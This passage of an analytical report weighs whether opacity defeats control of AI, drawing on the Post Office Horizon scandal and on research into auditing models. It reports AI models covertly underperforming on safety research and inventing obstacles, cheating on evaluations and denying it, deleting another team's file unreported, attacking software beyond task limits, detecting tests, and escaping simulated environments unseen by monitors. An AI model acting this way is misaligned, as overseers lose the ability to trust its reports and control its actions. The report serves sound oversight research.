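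Complete records can also be too large to use. The Week's *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback* reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence surprised an inquiry into alleged killings by special forces in Afghanistan with 97 million more documents. The ministry thought that about 1,200 might be relevant. A company with thousands of AI agents could produce logs on that scale. Investigators would probably have to search them with AI, and then check the search for the kind of mistakes Greenblatt found at OpenAI.

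### Staff who can testify or refuse

Simon Clarke, the barrister who wrote the 2013 advice, heard soon afterwards that someone had ordered staff to destroy the minutes of a meeting about Horizon's faults. He warned in writing that a decision to do this might be a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice, and the Court of Appeal was able to read that warning more than seven years later.

Keeping an institution silent is hard because anyone in it may object or leak. Suppose 100 people know a secret and each has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that the secret lasts the year is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If 100 copies of one model know it, they may all decide alike, and the chance could be close to 98%. For real institutions 13% is too low, because people also share loyalties and fears. Faults in the Post Office's Horizon computer system stayed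 hidden for many years, and many witnesses at the inquiry were still very reluctant to accept that Post Office employees had known about them.

A company can also retrain a model that objects until it stops refusing, and the new version may retain nothing of the old one's objections. The Post Office could have stopped taking Clarke's advice, but it couldn't have retrained him or erased what he knew. Developers can also train a model to refuse illegal orders, and thousands of copies might then refuse where some officials would have obeyed. A lot therefore depends on who controls the training and whether anyone else can check it.

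An investigator can restore a model to the moment before it acted and question it as often as she likes, whereas a human witness forgets things and has time to prepare a story. But the model's answers may be inaccurate, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added two numbers was, so she would have to check them against other evidence.

### Familiar motives

The judges easily understood the Post Office's documents once they had them. Post Office staff wanted to save money, win cases and protect Horizon's reputation. An investigator who recognises such motives can guess where to look. If a clerk steals, an auditor can trace the money. An AI agent that falsifies a test result because training rewarded high scores gains nothing that an auditor could trace. It may also behave in ways that no investigator would think of, as the program did when it used snow to tell wolves from huskies.

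Assuming familiar motives can also mislead people. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office assumed that the manager had been dishonest or at best careless, both common reasons for money to go missing from a till. Fujitsu recorded in April 2001 that Royal Mail engineers had seen "phantom" transactions appear in a branch, but still concluded that the operator had made a mistake. People may similarly misread an AI system if they assume that it must have humanlike aims because it gives humanlike reasons.

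Investigators will at least recognise the motives of the people around an AI system. If a company has a financial reason to hide a fault, its emails and accounts may reveal this, however strange the model is.

### Speed and identical copies

Courts convicted roughly 70 people a year on Horizon evidence. That number was limited partly because lawyers had to prepare each case, and automated decisions have no such limit. The total number of people a system wrongs is about the number it wrongs each day multiplied by the days it takes to correct it. If a bank's fraud detector checked 100,000 accounts a day and wrongly froze one in 10,000, it would wrong 10 people a day. That would add up to 1,000 people if the bank took 100 days to correct it, and 73,000 if it took 20 years.

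Aguirre's slow executive faces an extreme version of this problem. But engineers can replace faulty software everywhere within a day or so, which is faster than a ministry can retrain its officials. For an AI system, most of T may be the time it takes people to notice the fault and admit it, as it was for Horizon.

Identical copies of a system tend to fail in the same way, which can make the harm worse but the cause easier to find. If dozens of managers of previously good character report losses they can't explain soon after getting the same new software, faulty software is a much better explanation than a wave of theft. Each Post Office manager could see only her own accounts. The Post Office could have compared them, but it held each manager responsible for her own shortfall. Similarly, an evaluator who finds a fault in one copy of a model has probably found it in all of them, whereas she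 can infer little about one official from a fault in another.

People can produce identical failures without machines. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into bonds and divided the bonds into slices. The safest slice lost money only after borrowers' defaults had wiped out the others. Banks then bundled slices of many bonds into new securities called collateralised debt obligations. Suppose one of these drew on 100 bonds with 3,000 mortgages each. If checking a mortgage took half an hour, one person would need about 75 years of full-time work to check them all. Most investors relied on credit ratings instead.

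The ratings depended heavily on how likely borrowers were to default together. Suppose a bond contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and its safest slice loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is less than one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country. Each borrower has a 32% chance of defaulting if prices fall and a 2% chance if they don't. Each borrower's overall chance of default is still 5% (0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%), but the safest slice now has about a one in ten chance of losing money.

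When American house prices fell, banks could not tell which other banks held the losses, and many stopped lending to one another. People had written every loan and contract involved, and mathematicians could follow the formulas behind the ratings. But the system as a whole was opaque to regulators, who mostly examined banks one at a time and did not see how many had made the same bet. The regulators lost control of the system for a while, and governments had to rescue several large banks. Overseers of AI could make the same mistake if they test each company's agents separately and never ask what would happen if all the agents failed on the same day.

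### Independent overseers

Banks paid the rating agencies to rate their securities. The Post Office was even less independent, since it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it controlled what defendants could see. This is an extreme case of self-referential opacity. Outsiders, including journalists, politicians and judges, eventually corrected the error.

Outsiders can investigate AI companies in the same way, and a court can order a company to produce documents, as it did with the Post Office. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI cannot compel the companies to hand over documents, because they are there by agreement. The Post Office inquiry had trouble getting documents even after it could legally demand them, which suggests that the evaluators' lack of this power matters.

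In one respect, AI models are easier to hand over for independent examination than institutions are. A developer can give an outside team a complete copy of a model and keep using the original, but a working ministry cannot be copied this way. Two teams could examine separate copies and compare their findings. Developers may refuse to share copies because they fear theft, but a regulator could have the teams work on secure computers. The teams' findings are less independent if both rely on similar AI tools for their analysis.

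### Institutions that depend on people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a difference that would remain even if AI had all the features discussed so far. They argue that institutions serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to avoid provoking the security forces too much, because they can refuse his orders or let someone else overthrow him.

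The second reason is that institutions have so far always needed people. If AI systems come to do most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing their profits, and AI police might never refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which are less accountable to their citizens because they need them less.

This can happen without any AI system rebelling, because companies and governments replace people to avoid falling behind competitors. Attempts to limit the damage in one place can increase it in another. For instance, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

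One reply is that dependence protects people less than this argument implies, and deliberate control protects them more. The Post Office depended on its branch managers every day and still ruined many of them. They got redress through courts, the press and Parliament. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly no longer work and don't serve in the army, but do vote. Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its democracy was well established before it found oil.

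These examples weaken the argument but don't refute it. A court's ruling has an effect only because officials carry it out, and Norway still needs its taxpayers and soldiers. Nobody knows whether votes and courts would be enough to restrain a government that didn't need its citizens for anything. A country could keep itself dependent on its citizens by reserving certain posts for humans, especially those whose holders can refuse an unlawful order. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people in this way to fall behind their competitors. That seems more likely for armies than for courts.

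Opacity would make this loss of influence harder to resist. Citizens can question a human official, but a review of decisions made by AI may depend on more AI. The loss could also happen without opacity. A ministry staffed by AI systems could publish a complete and accurate explanation of every decision. Citizens would then know exactly why it had cut their benefits, but they might still have no way to change the decision.

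### What opacity has to mean

The comparison with institutions raises a problem for defining opacity. If a system is opaque whenever its overseer cannot follow its workings, then ministries are opaque, because no minister can follow what several thousand officials do. Yet ministers have a good deal of control over their ministries, so opacity in this sense does not entail a loss of control.

Suppose instead that a system is opaque when its overseer lacks the knowledge that control requires. Then nobody fully controls an opaque system, but only because of how the word is defined. To find out whether a system was opaque, one would first have to find out what knowledge controlling it requires and whether the overseer has it, so calling the system opaque would add no information.

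The two definitions are easy to confuse. Evidence that nobody can follow all the workings of a large neural network supports opacity in the first sense, but the conclusion that nobody can control the network requires opacity in the second.

So far, this report has called a system opaque to someone who can't find out something about its workings that matters to their task. This definition leaves "matters" vague. If it means "is necessary for control", the definition is the same as the second one. A more exact definition is that a system is opaque to a particular overseer, with respect to a particular question about its workings, if she can't find a correct and well-supported answer in the time available, using the access and help she actually has.

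This does not settle whether she has control. That depends on whether her goal requires an answer to the question and whether she could act on the answer if she had it. The table applies the definition to several overseers.

| Overseer | Question | Time limit | Opaque to her? | Effect on her control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post Office investigator | Could a bug have caused this shortfall? | Before charging the manager | Often not, since she could ask Fujitsu | She could have prevented a wrongful prosecution |
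| Judge at the trial | The same | Before the verdict | Yes, while the Post Office withheld the error logs | She cannot ensure a fair trial |
| Bank regulator in 2006 | Which banks will fail if house prices fall everywhere? | Before they fall | Largely | Severe, because she cannot prepare |
| Finance minister | How did officials reach this revenue forecast? | Friday, when she signs the budget | Yes | Slight, if she can correct the budget later |
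| Hotels' finance director | Why does the agent prefer this supplier? | Before it places the order | Yes | None on maximum spending, some on quality |

On this definition, opacity and loss of control can each occur without the other. The prosecution went ahead because nobody looked for the answer, although the investigator could have found it, so control failed without opacity. The finance director faces opacity because she cannot find the answer, but her spending cap still works. If opacity does make an overseer lose control, that has to be shown from the facts of her situation, since it does not follow from the definition.

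The time limit also means that the finance director can make the agent less opaque by slowing it down, without any advance in interpretability. Suppose her staff need two days of experiments to find out why the agent has placed an unusual order. If the supplier receives the order within a minute, she cannot learn the agent's reasons in time to stop the order, so they are opaque to her. If the payment system holds unusual orders for three days, she can learn the reasons while there is still time to stop the order.

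A definition like this is easy to abuse because the result depends on who chooses the question. The Post Office kept asking whether Horizon showed a shortfall, which was always easy to answer. A developer could similarly pick questions it can answer and call its model transparent on that basis. It would be better for someone independent to set the questions before anyone knows which ones the developer can answer.

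Questions that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. A regulator who asks only whether each bank could survive its own losses will not discover that all of them might lose money together. An overseer may also accept a wrong answer because it seems well supported, as the courts did when they trusted Horizon. In both situations the system is opaque to her and she doesn't know it. Planted faults, like those for the hotels' critics, would reveal some of these mistakes. The Post Office could have put a known error into the accounts of a test branch and checked whether its investigators blamed the manager.

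## What overseers of present AI systems can and cannot find out

Researchers have tested how well investigators can find faults in AI models. They give a model a fault on purpose, ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it, and count how often the investigators succeed. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can compare what investigators learn from inside the model with what can be learned from outside it.

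### Searching a model for a planted fault

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an early experiment of this kind. They trained a model to give whatever answers the scoring system in its training would rate highly, even where that system made mistakes, and also trained it not to admit this. Four teams then looked for the hidden aim. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed to find it.

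Four teams and one model provide limited evidence. The successful teams also had two advantages at once, and searching the training data for odd documents can reveal a planted aim even if no one understands any of the model's neurons.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger experiment that compared the tools one at a time. They took copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a country. Some copies learned their behaviour from sample conversations that displayed it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

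The investigator was also a model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each attempt, it questioned a target at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. It made 16 attempts on every target with every set of tools. When it could only hold ordinary conversations, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts.

The most useful tool also worked from outside the target model. A helper model wrote many varied scraps of text, the target continued each one, and the investigator read the results. A model may reveal things when continuing a document that it hides when answering as an assistant. The investigator succeeded in 58.0% of its attempts with this tool.

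Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. One tool, meant to push the target towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

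The investigator, a single fairly small model, was part of the trouble. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the investigator used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from the noise, or failed to turn it into a guess. Experienced people might get more out of the same tools, so the experiment probably understates what interpretability can do.

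The investigator's success also depended on what it was looking for. In ordinary conversation it identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read conversations that a separate auditing program had held with the target, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. An overseer who uses only one method could easily misjudge how thorough she has been. She would also have a harder job than the investigator. Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, so the success rates do not measure how often an investigator would accuse a sound model. Even after a successful attempt, somebody has to work out which of the ten guesses is right.

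These results modestly favour the view that overseers can work from outside, and they weaken the impression left by the experiment with four teams. But the outside tools did better mainly on models that had learned from documents. Their advantage mostly disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. If tools that look inside could reliably find the hidden behaviour in those models, the evidence would favour comprehension instead.

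Interpretability can also be useful when it explains little. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI now uses probes as the first layer of monitoring. A probe is a small program trained to recognise a pattern in a network's internal activity, which it can do without identifying the cause. Other models then review the reasoning and actions, and alert a person if necessary. When OpenAI replayed the records of July's attack on Hugging Face through this system, it raised an alarm at the point about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

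Catching an incident that has already happened is easier, because the monitor's designers know what went wrong. A second case is better evidence. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. It isn't clear how much the probes contributed to either success, because the system's other layers read text and actions.

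Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current methods of auditing models to degrade further. He wants developers to agree on limits to how capable their models may become until they can monitor and understand them better. As an example of what they would have to achieve first, he gives a successor to the monitoring of visible reasoning. Coming from a developer's chief scientist, the proposal lends some support to the view that control needs comprehension, though the milestone he names is a better monitor, which falls well short of a full explanation.

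### What a model writes before it answers

A model's visible reasoning is ordinary text, so it is far easier to read than weights. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), endorsed by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, among others, recommended that developers use this reasoning for oversight alongside other methods, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

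A few months earlier, Anthropic's researchers had tested whether models write down what influences their answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian article on this research, describes how the researchers gave models test questions with hints about how to answer them. If a hint changed a model's answer, the model had used it, and an honest account of its reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models often wrote false arguments for these answers and left out the hint.

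The test may be too strict. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. Suppose a student sees "12" pencilled in the margin and starts by checking whether 12 fits the equation. Her working reflects the hint even if she never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. If that were true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than 60% of its explanations would count as faithful, instead of 25%.

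The usefulness of visible reasoning depends on how much a model can do without it. Using a hint takes no effort, so a model does not need to write about it. But if a model has to work out a complicated plan in text, a monitor can read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

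In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked AI monitorability for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release. A system is monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it misbehaving (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI had warned of such a decline in May, in a report based on 25 interviews with experts (introduced in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*).

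The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. The researchers rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. A model that can do this much unwritten work has less need to put a plan where a monitor can read it, although solving mathematics problems is not the same as planning to deceive someone.

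In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models became better at unwritten reasoning as they became better at predicting text, the skill taught in the first and largest stage of their training. Some changes of architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' ability to control what their visible reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect indicators, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

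People disagree about how much of this decline in monitorability is the developer's choice. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that a model can compute for longer before it produces each piece of text, which may make the text sparser and harder to interpret. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that OpenAI attributed the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability to the model's greater ability and denied that the architecture was the cause. A developer can undo a change of architecture, but it is much less likely to give up ability, since customers pay for that.

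The business magazine Inc. Russia mentions an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model writing out long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power for each answer. Kroll's point that complexity is a choice applies here, at least within limits, because a company could pay for the more easily monitored model. A regulator could also require this, for example in hospitals.

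AI models have quickly become better at controlling the text of their reasoning. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its reasoning models struggled to do this. Later that year, it tested whether models could follow instructions to change their reasoning while they worked on a task. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less.

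A model that can do this when asked does not necessarily do it in secret. AISI's similar tests also used explicit instructions, and the models had difficulty leaving something out for tens of thousands of words. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor in some of OpenAI's tests.

AISI also tested evasion more directly by telling models to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, ifeng reports, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). It was also an early version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed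 the most complicated steps. AISI's newest test model, whose developer it has not named, reached 32%. Together, these results show a trend across models more clearly than they show how dangerous any one model is.

Visible reasoning was the easiest way to find out what a model was doing, and in about a year it has become much less dependable. This is the strongest evidence from present systems for the view that control fails without comprehension. Visible reasoning still has some use. The blogger thezvi, who is very worried about the trend, accepts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

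The trend might also be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes extra training that would make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. The training aims to improve even the least readable cases, preserve useful abilities, and avoid teaching the model to write reasoning that only looks honest. The paper builds the first two aims into the training, but says that no training objective can guarantee the third. It reduces the risk by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the training, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor checks for. If a leading developer trained a frontier model this way, and investigators then found planted plans in its reasoning as often as they did in 2025 models, most of the argument in the previous paragraph would no longer hold.

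### What outside tests can find

Overseers can sometimes find a problem by comparing an AI system's results, even when its visible reasoning doesn't reveal it. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra behaved oddly when it worked on AI safety research. It added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the visible reasoning in most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to do badly. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned.

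The researchers then wrote matched pairs of programming tasks, with one task in each pair presented as safety research and the other as research into making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria in the safety versions and about 16% in the others. Its score was more than a third lower because of how the work was described. The test uses the same method as sending a benefits model identical claims with different surnames.

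The comparison does not explain why. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, suggests that the model finds these tasks suspicious but avoids refusing them openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits his suggestion but doesn't prove it. If the model misunderstands what safety research is for, better instructions might be enough, but if it aims to make such research fail, it would have to be retrained or withdrawn. In the meantime, OpenAI could protect its work by giving these tasks to an older model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not behave like this.

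This case partly supports all three views. Researchers who knew the work noticed that something was wrong, as a good manager might, and an outside test confirmed it. Nobody has yet been able to explain what the model was doing. The test came after the researchers' suspicion, and without that suspicion there would have been no reason to compare safety tasks with others.

Tests can also measure faults that people already know to look for, such as cheating. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on exercises that required them to break into a simulated system and find hidden text. It counted a run as cheating if the model broke a rule or took a shortcut the exercise did not allow. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Nobody had encouraged the models to cheat, and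 the more capable ones did not cheat more, so AISI thinks the details of their training matter a great deal.

Asking the models whether they had cheated was a poor way to find out. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) says that they identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning didn't help much either. Some models wrote almost nothing about the relevant step, and others considered whether it was cheating and went ahead anyway. AISI used another model to read the records and had people check its work. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because the model reading the records may have missed some cases. If it missed one in four, the 67 cases it detected for GPT-5.4 would mean a total of about 89, or 19% of GPT-5.4's runs.

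The security company Gray Swan has since published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a comparison of 20 models that puts agents through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

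The cheating rates in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost 80 times as high. Others included 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. The hotels' finance director could use these rates to choose an agent without knowing anything about how the models work, and she would probably choose better than if she had read a long explanation of one of them.

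The 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios, so she should still ask how the cheating was spread among them. An agent that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. If her hotels' work resembled that one scenario, the right figure for her would be 20%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it harder for her to check for such a resemblance. AISI and Gray Swan tested different models on different tasks, so the difference between their figures doesn't mean that OpenAI's models have stopped cheating.

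Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports Gray Swan's broader view that a model's cheating on small tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. The warning seems reasonable. But honesty on small tasks is much weaker evidence of honesty on large ones, for the same reason that ministries check large payments separately.

For ordinary faults, these tests favour control from outside by a wide margin. An overseer can detect a difference between 0.8% and 62.8% with a few hundred runs, and no tool for looking inside a model has come close to measuring anything as useful to a buyer. A model with a very low score that often cheated in real use would do most to change this conclusion.

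### Tests that a model recognises

Such a model is possible because of evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. In November 2026 OpenAI published a study of how often six of its models wrote, in their visible reasoning, that they might be in a test. According to Exame, the models wrote this in 57% to 83.7% of their attempts at one particular test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of records of real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They were sometimes wrong, but they distinguished the two situations much better than chance.

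GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's table, also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the OpenAI report that thezvi quotes. Suppose that it never cheats when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in a share q of its runs. If r is its rate of cheating in the other runs, then

r = 0.8% / (1 − q)

If q is 57%, r is about 1.9%, and if q is 83.7%, r is about 4.9%. Either would be much worse than 0.8% but still far better than most of the results for the models at the bottom of the table, so the buyer's choice would not change. If q is 99%, however, r would be 80%.

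OpenAI's percentages come from a different test, so this only illustrates how much depends on q. They also include only the suspicions that a model wrote down. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything can presumably also suspect a test without writing anything, and thezvi says that GPT-6 Astra already did so. An overseer who reads the reasoning therefore gets a lower limit for q, but she needs an upper limit.

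However, a model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently as a result. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behavior changes. They can do this by making tests more realistic or by altering the model's internal activity, as Carlsmith suggests.

High rates of bad behaviour are harder to dismiss, since a model that cheats in most of its tests is not hiding it. They can still mislead if the model detects that it is in a simulation, because it may then attack targets it would leave alone if they were real. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation and found that it completed attacks on software outside the limits of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI considers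 awareness of the simulation the main weakness of these results. AISI still thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

Access to a model's weights does not yet remove adversarial opacity of this kind. A probe that could reliably detect when a model believed it was in a test would help a great deal, because it would supply the missing q. An overseer could then discard the runs in which the model was suspicious and apply the earlier calculation of failure rates to the rest.

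Overseers can also try to avoid this problem by using records of real use. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many of the more serious warnings. This is encouraging, because such tasks look like real work. But a monitor issues the warnings, and GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. If the monitor caught 80% of the older model's serious faults and only 40% of the newer one's, half as many warnings would mean the same number of faults. The evaluators who now work inside OpenAI would be well placed to plant faults and check how many the monitor catches, which would show how much of the difference is real.

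So evaluation awareness makes overseers rely more on understanding a system's internal workings, but only if the system does well in tests. A little of this understanding might be enough to show whether the system would have done as well unobserved. Overseers would need it much less if carefully checked samples of real work showed the same rates of cheating as tests did, across several generations of models.

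### Whether seeing more helps people catch mistakes

All of this assumes that overseers would do better if they could see how a system worked. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with about 3,800 participants in experiments published in 2021, before the present generation of models. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some saw the whole formula, including how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the model's estimate.

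People who saw a clear formula with few features were better at predicting the model's output. However, they did not follow its predictions any more closely, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that people had too much information to take in. A person following the arithmetic may not notice that an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms is unusual.

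The model was about as transparent as a model can be, so the result counts against the view that comprehension is enough for control, though the view in this report's fourth section is only that comprehension is necessary. The participants were also members of the public with only a few minutes' experience of the model. An engineer who has a month to investigate a fault uses an explanation quite differently.

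Newer studies have found something similar in AI monitors, which now do much of the reading that people used to do. Exame describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in GPT-6 Astra's records. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many records this comparison included or why the monitor got worse. The title of Brodsky (2026), *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, suggests one possible reason. The reasoning may have given a plausible excuse for an action that would otherwise have looked bad. Another possible reason is that models of the same family may share blind spots.

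This is compatible with OpenAI's earlier finding that reading the reasoning helps. Exame mentions further tests in which monitors that read the reasoning caught problems they missed when they saw only the actions. Whether the reasoning helps presumably depends on whether it reveals the plan or justifies it, and a monitor can't know in advance which it will do.

A simple remedy is to use two monitors, one that sees only the actions and one that also sees the reasoning, and to have a person investigate if either raises an alarm. The pair misses a violation only when both monitors miss it, so on those records it could miss no more than 19% of violations, however persuasive the reasoning was. If the monitors' mistakes were independent, the pair would miss about 10% (0.19 × 0.51). Using two monitors would also produce more false alarms. Many companies divide the checking of expense claims in the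 same way, so that the person who compares the receipts with the payments never hears the employee's explanation.

On this point, the evidence best supports the view that opacity is a problem of government. The same information made a monitor better or worse depending on who received it and what else they could see, and managers can control both without any advance in interpretability. This support is limited because it comes from one experiment with the public and a few with AI monitors. Experiments with trained investigators would be more informative. Researchers could give teams of investigators a week each with the models from *AuditBench*, mixed with sound models, and let half the teams see inside them. If the teams with this access found far more of the planted behaviours and wrongly flagged no more of the sound models, that would be good evidence that comprehension improves oversight.
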